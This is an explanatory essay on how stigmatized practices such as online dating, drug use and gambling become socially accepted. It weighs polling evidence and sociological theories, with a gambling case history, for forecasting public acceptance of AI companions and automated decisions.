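# How quickly stigmatized technologies and practices become normal, and what that says about acceptance of AI

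## What it means for a stigmatized practice to become normal

Normalization is the process by which people come to treat a stigmatized practice as ordinary. Divorce became normal in the United States, and writers on the subject often cite gambling, online dating, genetic testing and in vitro fertilization (IVF, in which doctors fertilize an egg outside the body) as other examples. The process can also stall or reverse, as it did for cigarette smoking, which was ordinary for much of the twentieth century but now meets with disapproval in many countries. Sociologists have written about the decline of stigmas since at least the 1960s, and pollsters have asked Americans every year since 2001 which practices on a list they find morally acceptable.

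People have recently begun to use these histories to predict how the public will respond to artificial intelligence. The predictions cover AI companions, which are chatbots used for friendship, emotional support or romance; AI agents, which carry out tasks such as buying or booking on a person's behalf; and automated decisions, in which a machine wholly or largely decides matters such as a job application, a loan or a prison sentence.

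One such prediction starts from online dating. Dehnert and Van Ouytsel (2023), in *The robots are here and the pleasure seekers are going to fall*, recall that less than a decade earlier many couples who had met through an app made up another story about how they met. By 2023, they write, the outlier was the person who had not found a partner on Tinder, Grindr or Hinge. They take this as a sign of how fast romantic conventions can change, and conclude that sexual and romantic relationships with AI systems will probably become more common before long. Others who draw the comparison start from the dating websites of the 1990s and put the change at a couple of decades. Dehnert and Van Ouytsel also report that people who use sexual technology are still stigmatized, and that the stigma is stronger for romantic AI systems and sex robots.

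The argument is reasonable as far as it goes, but it shifts from whether people accept a practice to how many people do it. Its evidence that online dating was once shameful is about what couples would admit, while its evidence that the shame has gone is about how many couples meet online. Its conclusion is about how many people will take up AI romance, which doesn't settle whether their neighbors will approve.

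### Stigma and normalization

In *Stigma* (1963), the sociologist Erving Goffman used the word for a "deeply discrediting" attribute that reduces its bearer in other people's minds from a whole person to a tainted one. He added that whether an attribute is discrediting depends on what people expect of its bearer. In some American jobs, he noted, workers without a college degree hid the fact, while in others the few with a degree hid it for fear of looking like failures. A practice is stigmatized, in this sense, when others think less of people for engaging in it, and the same practice can be stigmatized in one group but not in another.

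Goffman also distinguished between discredited people, whose stigma others can see or already know about, and discreditable people, who can still hide it. People who met a spouse through an app or who talk to a chatbot every night are discreditable in this sense. They have to decide whom to tell, and their silence makes the practice look rarer than it is.

"Normalization" has had more than one meaning. Goffman used it to describe how far sympathetic people would go in treating a stigmatized person as if the stigma did not exist. He treated the history of a stigma, meaning its origin, spread and decline in a particular society, as a separate subject, and gave divorce in the American upper middle class as an example. Later sociologists used the word for that history, and soon disagreed about what would count as evidence of normalization. British researchers in the 1990s saw illegal drug use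 rising among the young, and some declared it normal. Shiner and Newburn (1997), in *Definitely, maybe not*, granted that a growing share of young people had tried drugs, but found little evidence that the young accepted drug use widely enough to make it normal. Parker, Williams and Aldridge (2002), in *The Normalization of 'Sensible' Recreational Drug Use*, defended the idea with five measures: how easily people can get drugs, how many have tried them, how many use them, how far non-users tolerate "sensible" use, and how far the wider culture accommodates it. The two sides disagreed partly about numbers, but the harder disagreement was about non-users, because a practice can be popular without being normal if only its users defend it.

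Ordinary speakers mix the two ideas as well. In *Normality*, a 2016 set of psychology experiments, Bear and Knobe asked 92 people about 20 everyday quantities, such as daily hours of television. One group estimated the average amount, another gave the ideal amount, and a third said what amount was normal. People put average viewing at four hours and normal viewing at about three. For 14 of the 20 quantities, the "normal" figure fell between the average and the ideal, and in a statistical model the average had about twice the weight of the ideal in predicting the normal figure. The groups were small and the topics mostly harmless, so the exact weights may not carry over to stigmatized practices. Still, the result is a reason to distrust any survey that just asks whether something is "normal", because the answers mix how common people think the practice is with whether they like it.

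### Four things that "acceptance" can mean

Goffman remarked that people use the word "acceptance" vaguely, and it is also vague in forecasts about AI. It can mean at least four different things.

Adoption is the share of people who use a technology or engage in a practice. Moral acceptability is the share of people who say that doing so is morally acceptable, whether or not they would do it themselves. Disclosure is how willing the people who do it are to tell others. Legality is what the law permits, and it comes in degrees, since a government can license or restrict a practice without banning it. In February 2023, for example, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, and the developers then changed how the chatbot behaved. Having a relationship with a chatbot remained legal.

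These four need not move together. Suppose that in some invented country people begin to let chatbots write their letters of condolence, and that a pollster asks about it twice, ten years apart:

| | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who sent such a letter in the past year | 4% | 30% |
| Adults who call it morally acceptable | 45% | 38% |
| Senders who told the recipient | 50% | 20% |
| Law | Permitted | Permitted |

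Chatbot-written condolence letters save time and spare people an awkward task, so their use grows. The bereaved then start to suspect every letter they receive, more of them mind, and senders learn to keep quiet about using a chatbot. A journalist with accurate figures would report either that the practice had become normal or that it faced a backlash, depending on whether they looked only at use or only at moral acceptability.

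A practice can be common and still be stigmatized. In *Normalizing Deviants*, Lavin and Barnes (2020) give the examples of abortion and extramarital affairs, which people are expected to keep to themselves, and argue that this silence helps sustain the stigma. They also quote a woman who wrote anonymously in 2012, before any American state had legalized recreational marijuana, that she was a taxpayer, a homeowner, a mother and a "stoner".

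People also sometimes think a practice is morally wrong but should be legal, and the reverse is less common. Newport and Bird, in *On Abortion, Americans Discern Between Immoral and Illegal*, combined Gallup polls of Americans from 2013 to 2017. Almost half called abortion morally wrong, but only 20% wanted it illegal in all cases. About 29% thought it was wrong but should be legal in at least some circumstances, while only about 2% thought it was acceptable but should be illegal. The gap was smaller for doctor-assisted suicide and for gay and lesbian relations. Using the spread of permissive laws to measure moral approval will therefore often overstate it.

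### How to measure acceptance, and how far to trust the numbers

Legality is the easiest of the four to establish, since anyone can look up a statute. Evidence for the other three comes mostly from surveys, and partly from sales and usage records.

Gallup runs the longest regular American series on moral acceptability. In its May 2026 poll, Gallup (2026) read people a list of 20 behaviors in random order and asked whether each was, in general, "morally acceptable or morally wrong", regardless of whether they thought it should be legal. Birth control ranked highest, with 83% calling it morally acceptable, compared with 74% for divorce, 57% for gambling and 31% for pornography. Telling respondents to set the law aside helps separate moral acceptability from legality, two of the four meanings of "normal". But because the question is about behavior in general, it doesn't measure whether respondents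 would be upset if their son or daughter did it.

Question wording matters a good deal. In polls between 1996 and 1999, 52% to 61% of respondents said doctors should be allowed by law to "assist the patient to commit suicide" (Gallup, 2024). Gallup reports 71% support when the question instead describes ending the patient's life "by some painless means" at the request of the patient and family. The polls are from different years, so some of the gap may reflect a real change of opinion. To isolate the effect of wording, a pollster has to ask each version to a random half of the same sample. Wording probably affects surveys about AI even more, because the practices are new and people have no settled picture of them. A question about "talking to an app when lonely" and one about "having a romantic relationship with a machine" could describe the same user.

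Polls also have sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from asking some people instead of everyone. If a share p of n randomly chosen people give an answer, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is about 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n), or about 3 points for 1,000 people and an even split. Gallup reports 4 points for its 2026 sample of 1,001 adults because it weights the answers to match the population, which adds uncertainty. It asked each moral question of only about 750 of them, which raises the margin to 5 points.

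A comparison between two years carries the error of both, so if each poll has a margin of 5 points, the margin on the change is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. It shrinks when the share is close to 0% or 100%; for a practice that 83% accept, it is a little over 5. A three-point change therefore shows very little. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that acceptance of five of the 20 behaviors, including gambling, fell significantly between 2025 and 2026, by six to nine points each. If no opinions had changed, chance alone would still produce about one "significant" shift in a list of 20. Five in the same direction are harder to explain by chance, though many of the same respondents answered several of the questions, so an unusual sample would shift several results together. Several years of data would be more reliable evidence of a change than a single poll.

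People hide what they are ashamed of, so a survey that asks about a stigmatized act will usually undercount those who do it, especially when an interviewer is listening. One way around this is a list experiment. One random group sees four harmless statements and reports how many are true of them, without saying which. Another group sees the same four plus one about the stigmatized act. If the groups average 1.9 and 2.1, the difference suggests that 20% of people do it. The method needs much larger samples than a direct question to reach the same margin of error.

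Concealment makes normalization especially hard to measure, because people become more willing to admit a practice as its stigma fades. Suppose that 20% of people engage in a practice throughout a decade, but only half of them admit it at the start and 90% admit it at the end. The measured share would rise from 10% to 18% even though behavior had not changed. This could explain some of the recorded rise in online dating, if couples who once claimed to have met through friends now say they met online. People may also misreport their opinions, claiming more or less tolerance than they feel.

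Good Faith Media's *Gallup Study Finds U.S. Gambling at Ten-Year Low* (2026) reports that 45% of Americans had gambled in the past year, down from 64% in 2016. The 2026 survey added fantasy sports betting and cryptocurrency prediction markets to its list of activities, which could only raise the figure, so the change in definition is unlikely to explain the decline. Participation fell even as many states were legalizing sports betting.

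### What a forecast of acceptance has to specify

Arguing that AI romance will become normal because online dating did is forecasting by analogy. Forecasters call a set of similar past cases a reference class, and they call how often or how quickly something happened in that set a base rate. If six out of ten comparable practices won majority approval within 30 years, the base rate is 60%, and a forecaster would start there and adjust for whatever is peculiar to the new case. A single analogy is a reference class with one member, usually one that someone picked because it became accepted. Such arguments seldom mention animal cloning, which 27% of Americans considered morally acceptable in a 2026 Gallup poll, the lowest share on record. Dehnert and Van Ouytsel offer a mixed comparison, observing that the use of sex toys has become generally accepted while users of newer sexual technology remain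 stigmatized.

The choice of cases matters less if nobody can tell whether the forecast came true. The forecast "AI relationships will become normal" could hardly turn out false, since some people will always treat them as normal. A testable forecast has to specify the use, the population, the measure and the date.

People judge different parts and uses of a technology separately. According to Gallup, Americans widely regard IVF as morally acceptable but split 49% to 43% over destroying the frozen embryos it leaves behind. A widower and a married man may use identical chatbot software, but if people see the married man's use as a form of infidelity, the relevant comparison is extramarital affairs, which 7% of Americans call acceptable.

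Whether a practice counts as normal depends on the population, because averages hide wide disagreement. In Gallup's 2026 data, Democrats were 55 points more likely than Republicans to find abortion morally acceptable. The share of political independents who accepted gambling fell by 13 points in a single year. Nearly all of these figures are American, so a forecast for Italy or Japan would need figures from that country.

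The date of a forecast matters because approval can rise for twenty years and then fall in the next five. Gallup says the long American trend toward more permissive views has largely leveled off or reversed in recent years, although most of the behaviors it tracks remain more acceptable than they were 25 years ago. Forecasts for 2030 and 2050 could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same history.

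A checkable version of the online-dating prediction might be that by May 2036, at least 60% of American adults will tell a telephone poll that it is morally acceptable for an unmarried adult to have a romantic relationship with a chatbot. Dehnert and Van Ouytsel forecast that such relationships will become more common, which could happen without 60% of adults approving of them. The threshold is 60% to allow for polling error, since a result of 52% with a 5-point margin of error would not show whether a majority approved.

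## Theories of why stigma fades or lasts

A forecast that most Americans will accept chatbot romance by 2036 depends on some idea of what makes approval rise. Four explanations are useful, mainly because they lead to different expectations about how fast approval rises. Some theorists look at how people copy one another, others at the arguments people hear, and others at what governments, companies and newspapers do. Economists who study repugnance instead ask why some objections last for centuries.

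### Thresholds and hidden opinion

People often hold back from a disreputable activity until they see others taking part. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, modeled this by giving each person a threshold, the share of a group that has to join in before that person will. He mostly used the example of a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, but he meant the model to cover any yes-or-no choice whose drawbacks depend on how many others make it. His other examples include women in Korean villages who wait to use birth control until enough of their neighbors do.

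In Granovetter's example, each person in a crowd of 100 joins a riot once a certain number of others are rioting. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. The two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, only the instigator riots, because nobody will join a single rioter. Granovetter imagined newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

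In general, let r(t) be the share who have joined by time t, and F(x) the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. Then

r(t+1) = F[r(t)]

and the process stops when it reaches a share for which F(r) = r. The 100-person example is contrived, since no real crowd has exactly one person at each threshold, but smoother distributions can be just as touchy. Suppose the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation (a measure of how widely they spread) is 12, the equation gives a final total of about four participants. If it is 13, nearly everyone joins. A pollster who measured average reluctance would get the same answer in both crowds.

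Under this model, a stigma could remain unchanged for decades and then fade within a few years, while the same stigma might never fade in a very similar society. The model is therefore poor at predicting dates. It is more useful for showing that a long flat stretch in the polls is weak evidence that attitudes will stay the same.

The economist Timur Kuran argued in *Now out of Never* (1991) that the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised everyone, including the people who made them, because people who disliked their governments had hidden it and so had misled one another about the chances of a successful uprising. Once enough of them lost their fear, opposition could grow very quickly. Kuran called this concealment preference falsification. In *Preference Falsification* (2025), Sunstein counts the French Revolution, the Arab Spring and the elections of both Barack Obama and Donald Trump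 among the events it made hard to anticipate. Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in an interview that people dislike falsifying their preferences and are worse off for doing it. That would help explain why they stop so quickly once it seems safe to.

The idea also applies to stigma, because people see only the views that others disclose. Suppose that 60 of 100 people privately think nothing of dating websites but only five ever say so. Everyone concludes that the stigma is strong, so the other 55 stay quiet. One talkative couple could then prompt many others to speak up, and a pollster would record a rapid change of opinion that had mostly happened years earlier. Where a practice is fashionable, people who object may also keep quiet, so approval that looks solid may be fragile.

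The main weakness of the account is that nobody can observe the thresholds beforehand, so it fits a slow change, a sudden change or no change equally well. Granovetter acknowledged that he took people's preferences as given and did not try to explain them. In his simple version, nobody can leave the riot, so participation can only rise. It would need extending to cover cigarettes, or the recent fall in approval of gambling. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012), an essay on Tom Slee's website, argues that commentators who credited the Arab Spring to social media were drawing on these models but had left out important things.

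### Moral arguments

Granovetter set aside the question of why some practices gain approval and others don't. Researchers connected with the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm have proposed an answer, which they call moral argument theory. They argue that opinions spread when people can defend them with the kinds of argument that nearly everyone accepts.

The group borrows from moral foundations theory, in which psychologists sort moral arguments into a few kinds. Arguments about harm, fairness and liberty are "individualizing", and arguments about loyalty, authority and purity are "binding". In surveys, liberals mostly say that only individualizing arguments matter to them, while conservatives give weight to both kinds. "This hurts people" can therefore persuade almost anyone, but "this is indecent" persuades mainly conservatives. The researchers add that people sometimes hear arguments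 for views they don't hold and occasionally change their minds, and that each side of an issue can credibly use only certain arguments. They call having more individualizing arguments than the other side an "argument advantage".

Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, express this in two equations. Let l be the share of liberals who hold the advantaged opinion, c the share of conservatives who do, q the share of liberals in the population, and p the share of everyone who holds it. In each period a person hears an argument for somebody else's opinion with probability d. Conservatives who hear an argument for the other side switch with probability s, whichever side that is. Liberals switch to the advantaged opinion with probability s, but away from it with probability only (1 − a)s, where a is the size of the argument advantage, between 0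 and 1. Then:

change in l = d·s·[(1 − l)·p − (1 − a)·l·(1 − p)]

change in c = d·s·q·(l − c)

For example, in a population of 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives, half of each group accepts some practice. Everyone hears one argument per round (d = 1), the switching probability is 10%, and acceptance has an advantage of 0.4 among liberals. Of the 500 liberals who object, half hear a case for acceptance and 25 of them switch. Of the 500 who accept, half hear a case against, but the advantage lowers their switching rate to 6%, so only 15 switch. Acceptance among liberals rises from 50% to 51%, while acceptance among conservatives stays the same because 25 people switch each way. In the next round, conservatives hear from a slightly more accepting population, and their acceptance rises by a twentieth of a percentage point.

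Conservatives therefore follow liberals with a delay. In *A cultural evolution theory for contemporary polarization trends in moral opinions*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2024) consider the related hypothesis that opinion follows an S-shaped curve among liberals and a similar, later one among conservatives, so the gap between them would widen and then close. If that is right, growing polarization over a practice may be a stage in its acceptance, and forecasters shouldn't automatically read it as a backlash.

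*Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) describes a survey method for measuring argument advantage. Participants answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether they favor the death penalty for murder. They then see a list of generic arguments ("someone acts unfairly", for instance) and tick the ones that justify their answer and, separately, the ones they would expect from someone who gave the opposite answer. For each individualizing argument, the researchers subtract the share who ticked it for "no" from the share who ticked it for "yes". The average of these differences is the argument advantage of "yes", on a scale from −1 to 1. In an example from *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2022), one participant ticks two of four kinds of individualizing argument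 for "yes" and one for "no", which gives a score of 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25.

Any tendency for people to credit their own side with the better arguments seems to affect the scores only slightly. In the same study, scores based on liberals' answers correlated at 0.92 with scores based on conservatives' answers, so people who disagree about an issue still largely agree about which arguments belong to which side.

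In 2019, Strimling and three colleagues ran the main test of the theory by comparing argument advantage with American polling on 74 moral issues from 1972 to 2016. According to *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025), the advantage in individualizing arguments explained more than half of the variation in how fast opinions changed, while binding arguments explained little. In a Stockholm University announcement, Strimling gave gay rights as an example of fast change, since supporters of same-sex marriage appeal to fairness and opponents to authority and purity. Opinion on euthanasia and on banning pornography has moved more slowly because both sides have powerful arguments.

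That is a good fit for a theory of public opinion, but participants rated the arguments in recent years, after most of the change had happened. If the success of the gay rights movement taught Americans to see the issue as one of fairness, then the change in opinion partly shaped how they rated the arguments. Agreement between liberals and conservatives doesn't rule this out, since both may have learned the same lesson. The group has also forecast later surveys, and those forecasts are a better check on the theory than its fit to the past.

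Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues extended the test to 33 issues in 94 societies. They measured change in the log-odds of each opinion, which is the logarithm of the share of people who hold it divided by the share who don't. This measure lets researchers compare practices that start from very different levels of support. Worldwide, the log-odds of finding homosexuality justifiable rose by about 0.65 per decade, which multiplies the odds by 1.9. At that rate, a country starting at 30% would reach 45% in ten years. Across all 33 issues, the correlation between argument advantage and rate of change was 0.63.

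The exceptions matter as much for forecasting. Support for giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens fell, although it had one of the largest argument advantages on the list. Strimling and colleagues suggest that it fell because the number of migrants had grown and people worried about the economic and social consequences. A theory of fixed arguments does not cover such changes. Acceptance of soft drugs rose almost as fast as acceptance of homosexuality, despite having less than half the argument advantage. The assumption of fixed arguments looks especially doubtful for a new technology, because evidence of harm can appear or disappear within a year. The same research group has since applied its approach to uses of AI.

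An experiment by Jansson and Strimling tested the assumption about who responds to what. They recruited Americans online and asked how far they agreed with nine moral stances, on a scale from −100 to 100. A week later the participants rated the same stances again. One group did so without reading anything, one after reading a short binding argument for each stance, and one after reading an individualizing argument. The 375 people in the final sample changed their ratings by these average amounts:

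| | No argument | Binding argument | Individualizing argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | −3.3 | −5.5 | +5.6 |
| Conservatives | −3.5 | +4.5 | +5.7 |

Individualizing arguments moved both groups by about nine points compared with reading nothing. Binding arguments moved conservatives by eight points and had no reliable effect on liberals. This supports the assumption, though the effects are small on a 200-point scale, and participants gave their ratings immediately after reading, so the experiment does not show whether the changes lasted. Several of the stances were restrictive. For example, the individualizing argument for banning pornography was that the business exploits women and puts them at risk of abuse. On this theory, arguments about harm could therefore also make a practice less accepted, especially if it has identifiable victims.

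Under this theory, opinion should drift steadily, faster for practices with a larger advantage in arguments and barely at all where both sides have good arguments. Strimling told the magazine Nautilus that the process "can't work unless people are actually discussing it", which limits it for practices that people are too ashamed to mention. Strimling and colleagues accept that their forecasts ignore single events, such as Supreme Court decisions and statements by political leaders. They expect the effects of these events to be temporary, while arguments keep pushing in the same direction.

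### Legitimation by law, business and the press

Other scholars emphasize legitimation, the process by which laws, firms and the press come to present a practice as proper business. Once a legislature licenses an activity it used to ban, banks can lend to the companies involved, and the companies can advertise and hire lobbyists. Reporters who once covered the activity as crime begin to cover it as an industry with jobs, earnings and taxes. People with no strong view encounter it as an industry and come to see it as ordinary. Ashlee Humphreys traced this process in newspaper coverage of casino gambling.

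Max Weber puzzled over how banking and money-making became honorable after people had condemned them as greed for centuries, as Roth (2007) recalls in *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets*. According to world society theory, governments adopt the norms of a global elite to gain standing abroad, and those norms may then spread among their citizens.

On this account, approval should rise in steps, soon after legalization or a large marketing campaign, and fastest where some company stands to profit. But the profit motive can't be essential. In mid-nineteenth-century Stockholm, people found it scandalous for unmarried couples to live together, and it has long since become the norm for Swedish couples without any industry promoting it. Strimling and colleagues, who give this example, report that one historian attributed the beginnings of the practice to the rising cost of getting married.

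It is harder to tell whether the law or public opinion changed first. Politicians often relax a law because voters have already changed their minds. In colonial America, courts could imprison people who failed to pay their debts or sentence them to indentured servitude. Roth describes how servitude then became more repugnant and debt less so, and how bankruptcy laws became less punitive as a result. Laws passed before opinion has shifted may also fail to change it. The United States banned the sale of alcohol nationwide in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933. More recently, Americans' approval of gambling fell while many states were legalizing sports betting. A defender of the theory could reply that press coverage of betting had turned hostile by then. That may be true, but testing it requires measuring the coverage separately from the opinion it is supposed to explain.

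Legitimation and moral argument could also work together, with powerful people choosing which arguments the public hears. Matt Miles, a political scientist, told Nautilus that the people who connect moral foundations to policy end up being the powerful people in society. Strimling was more doubtful about how much framing can do: "You're kind of stuck with the arguments that fit your position." Miles's view implies that a well-funded industry can speed up its own acceptance considerably, while Strimling's implies that advertising helps mostly when a practice already has good arguments behind it.

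### Repugnance

Alvin Roth, an economist who has helped design systems for allocating donated kidneys, began studying repugnance because other people's distaste kept limiting what he could propose. He calls a transaction repugnant when some people want to take part in it and others don't want them to. In 1998, for example, Californians voted by 60% to 40% to ban restaurants from serving horse meat, with support from voters who would never have ordered it themselves. The law did not protect diners' health, and it did not spare the horses, since selling their meat as pet food apparently remained legal.

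Roth describes some practices that lost their stigma and others that gained one. Lending money at interest was once widely considered repugnant and is now ordinary in most of the world, although scholars commonly interpret Islamic law as forbidding it. Indentured servitude was once a common way for Europeans to pay for the Atlantic crossing, but people now find it so repugnant that the law forbids even selling oneself into it.

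Objections to life insurance faded over time. In the early 1800s, many people recoiled from pricing a life and betting on the date of death. Roth takes the case from the sociologist Viviana Zelizer, whose 1979 history dates the change in attitude to the later nineteenth century. Part of the objection was practical, because a policy on a stranger's life gives the holder a reason to want the stranger dead. In a 1911 Supreme Court case, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. called this "a sinister counter interest in having the life come to an end". Lawmakers addressed this problem with "insurable interest" laws, which restricted who could benefit from a policy. The discomfort about pricing a life remained, but it weakened as insurance became familiar.

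Some of the repugnance toward life insurance survives in the trade in existing policies. Investors now buy policies from elderly or terminally ill people who want cash while they are alive, and profit when the sellers die. The insurance industry itself lobbies against this trade. Roth points out that companies selling annuities, which pay a fixed income until death, also gain when customers die early, yet attract much less criticism. Life insurance gives the legitimation theory some support, since the law helped make the practice acceptable.

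Other objections have lasted. Most countries prohibit the sale of kidneys, although a person can live in good health with one and patients with kidney failure need them. People object largely to the payment. They praise those who give a kidney away, and they have accepted kidney exchange, in which two patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Roth finds the same pattern with adoption, which people accept as long as the birth mother is not paid. Removing the feature people object to may therefore be a better way to make a practice normal than waiting for the objection to fade.

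Dwarf tossing, in which customers pay to throw a small person, shows why stigma may not fade with time. In the 1990s, a French performer went to court against local bans that had put him out of work. He argued that there was no work for dwarfs in France and that dignity consists in having a job. He lost in 1995 in France's highest administrative court, which held that the activity affronted human dignity, and later lost before the United Nations Human Rights Committee. If the complaint had been that performers got hurt, helmets and padding might have answered it. That would have been a performance objection, which can fade as a practice or technology becomes safer or works better. The court instead raised a principle objection, which remains even if everything works perfectly. Much of the disagreement about how far acceptance of AI will go is about which objections to it are performance objections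 and which are principle objections.

Roth gives no rate of change, but he concludes that repugnance can last a very long time and that laws and institutions can change relatively quickly once it weakens. He also says that repugnance is hard to predict, and his examples show similar practices getting different reactions. Prediction markets on many current events thrived, but in 2003 the US government dropped a planned market on terrorism-related events after the Senate minority leader accused its backers of proposing to "trade in death". A purchasing agent who takes a kickback from a supplier is breaking the law, yet business travelers keep the frequent-flyer miles from tickets their employers paid for. In 2007, European rules restricted genetically modified crops, while crops altered by traditional crossbreeding met with little objection.

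The account's weakness is that it describes these differences without explaining them. Roth chose his cases to illustrate the phenomenon, so they can't show how often repugnance fades. Repugnance is also hard to separate from other objections. Limits on gambling and drugs reflect worries about addiction and crime as well as distaste, and Roth notes that addiction raises doubts about whether the parties are willing in the usual sense. The Stockholm researchers might say that much repugnance is opinion backed by binding arguments, and so should slowly lose support. Kidney sales would be a good test, because supporters can appeal both to the lives saved and to the donor's freedom of choice.

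### When a practice is common but disliked

The four accounts differ most over practices that many people engage in and many people disapprove of. Pornography is an example. It is legal for American adults and widely used, but fewer than a third of Americans tell Gallup that it is morally acceptable. Each account leads to a different view of that figure and of what will happen next:

- On the threshold account, the figure may be too low, because users and their friends are hiding what they think. Approval could jump if enough people spoke openly, and nobody can say when. More use would make little difference as long as it stayed private.
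- For the Stockholm group, the number of users doesn't matter much either. There are strong arguments on both sides, freedom against exploitation, so opinion should move slowly, and new evidence of harm to performers could push it down.
- A legitimation theorist would look to the industry's standing. Approval should rise if mainstream companies, advertisers and newspapers began to treat pornography as a normal business, and legality alone has not been enough to make them do so.
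- On Roth's account, high use and strong disapproval can coexist indefinitely. He attributes limits on pornography partly to revulsion at commercializing sex, and neither wider use nor a better product removes that objection.

If people expressed much more approval in an anonymous questionnaire than to a telephone interviewer, that would favor the threshold account. Similar answers would suggest that the disapproval is sincere, but would not show which of the other three accounts is right about whether it will last.

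## Case history: gambling

Gambling is a good test of whether laws and companies can make a vice respectable. Casinos were once legal in only one state, and most Americans can now bet on sports from their phones. Public approval grew much less than the industry and has fallen sharply since 2022.

### How gambling became legal

Nevada legalized casinos in 1931 and had the only legal ones in the country until 1978. Gamblers elsewhere mostly broke the law, and much of the public associated the gambling business with organized crime. In the early 1950s, Americans watched mobsters dodge questions at televised Senate hearings led by Estes Kefauver. According to a history on the website What It Means to Be American, Attorney General Robert Kennedy tried and failed to break the mob with the Federal Wire Act, which made it a crime to send gambling information across state lines.

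Public opinion was less hostile to gambling than the law was. Americans split 51% to 49% in 1938 over whether government lotteries would "produce an unwholesome gambling spirit in this country", according to Gallup's 2018 review of its old polls. In the 1940s, support for using lotteries to pay for public services ranged from 45% to 54%. When legal gambling began to expand, about half the public was therefore willing to consider at least one form of it, a level of support that few stigmatized practices have had.

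New Hampshire started a state lottery in 1964, and New York soon followed. The anthropologist Rebecca Cassidy, in *How Corporations Shape Our Understanding of Problems with Gambling and Their Solutions*, traces the larger expansion to the 1970s, when the prospect of tax revenue attracted state governments. New Jersey voters approved casinos for Atlantic City in 1976, and the first opened in 1978. In 1988 Congress passed the Indian Gaming Regulatory Act, which let tribes run full casinos on their land if they reached an agreement with the state.

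Sports betting came last. In 1992 Congress barred states from authorizing it, with exceptions for a few, such as Nevada, that already allowed some form of it. New Jersey fought the law for years because it wanted betting at its casinos and racetracks. On May 14, 2018, in *Murphy v. NCAA*, the Supreme Court struck the law down, ruling that Congress can't dictate what state legislatures may legalize. By October 2024, 38 states had legalized sports betting (Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio, *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling*, 2024). Americans bet more than $100 billion with the large sportsbooks in 2023, over a quarter more than the year before (Fortune, 2024).

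| Legal step | Adults taking part, at the nearest available date |
|---|---|
| 1964: New Hampshire starts a lottery | About 11% gambled in a casino each year (1950s and early 1960s) |
| 1988: Congress sets rules for tribal casinos | 20% gambled in a casino (1989) |
| Mid-2000s: 28 states allow casinos | 25% to 30% gambled in a casino (2003 and 2004) |
| 2018: states may legalize sports betting | 6% bet on sports online (2022), then 10% (2025) |

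ScienceBlog's *How did gambling become legitimate?* gives the earliest casino figure, one person in nine, and the 2004 figure, one in four. The 20% and the 30% come from Gallup's *Fewer U.S. Adults Say They Gamble*. Casino-going roughly doubled in four decades, while the number of states with casinos went from one to 28. Easier access could explain some of that growth without any change in attitudes. A Connecticut resident who wanted to play blackjack legally in 1960 had to cross the country, but by 2004 could drive to a casino in about an hour.

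The amount wagered grew much faster than the number of gamblers. Cassidy cites an increase in legal wagers from $17 billion in 1974 to $482 billion in 1994. These figures overstate the growth, since consumer prices roughly tripled over the period and a gambler who wins $20 and stakes it again adds to the total twice. Even so, the increase was far larger than any change in public opinion over those years.

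### What newspapers wrote about casinos

Ashlee Humphreys, a marketing scholar, studied how the press came to treat casinos as a proper business. She collected every article in the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and *USA Today* from 1980 to 2007 that had "casino" in its headline or opening paragraph. From these 7,211 articles, she sampled 600 to code for the kinds of language they contained.

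She published the results in two papers. In the one on what she calls megamarketing, a firm's efforts to win over several interested parties at once, Humphreys sorted the coverage into frames, or ways of presenting a subject, such as crime, business and regulation. The mix of frames changed over the 27 years, and different parties used them to argue about whether casinos were acceptable. The other paper, *Semiotic Structure and the Legitimation of Consumption Practices* (Humphreys 2010), shows the direction of the change most clearly. She found four ideas running through the coverage: purity, filth, wealth and poverty. Before 1988 journalists mostly wrote about casinos in terms of purity and filth, and after the tribal gaming law they turned increasingly to wealth and poverty. A reporter in the early 1980s might have asked whether a casino would corrupt a town, and one in the 1990s whether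 it would bring jobs. Opponents adapted too, since the complaint that casinos take money from the poor is also about money.

Humphreys concludes that changes in the law altered how journalists wrote, and that journalists in turn shaped what consumers thought. The evidence for the first claim is decent, because the language shifted after a change in the law. But she places turning points at legal actions in 1976, 1988 and 1999, and the articles she studied start in 1980, so they can't show a shift in 1976. Casinos also multiplied after 1988, which would lead to more stories about earnings and construction even if no journalist thought better of gambling.

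The available polls do not support the second half, about consumers. Pew Research Center (2010) compares its 2006 survey with a Gallup poll from April 1989, a span that covers most of the period when the language of business was taking over. Approval of casino gambling fell from 54% to 51%, approval of lotteries fell from 78% to 71%, and approval of betting on professional sports stayed at 42%. Over nearly the same years, the number of states with lotteries rose from 32 to 41. *Going Legit*, a summary of marketing research, concludes from Humphreys's work that firms succeed to the degree that they can reshape their social and political environment. Casino companies did reshape the law and newspaper coverage, but they had much less success changing people's opinion of gambling, and they may not have needed to.

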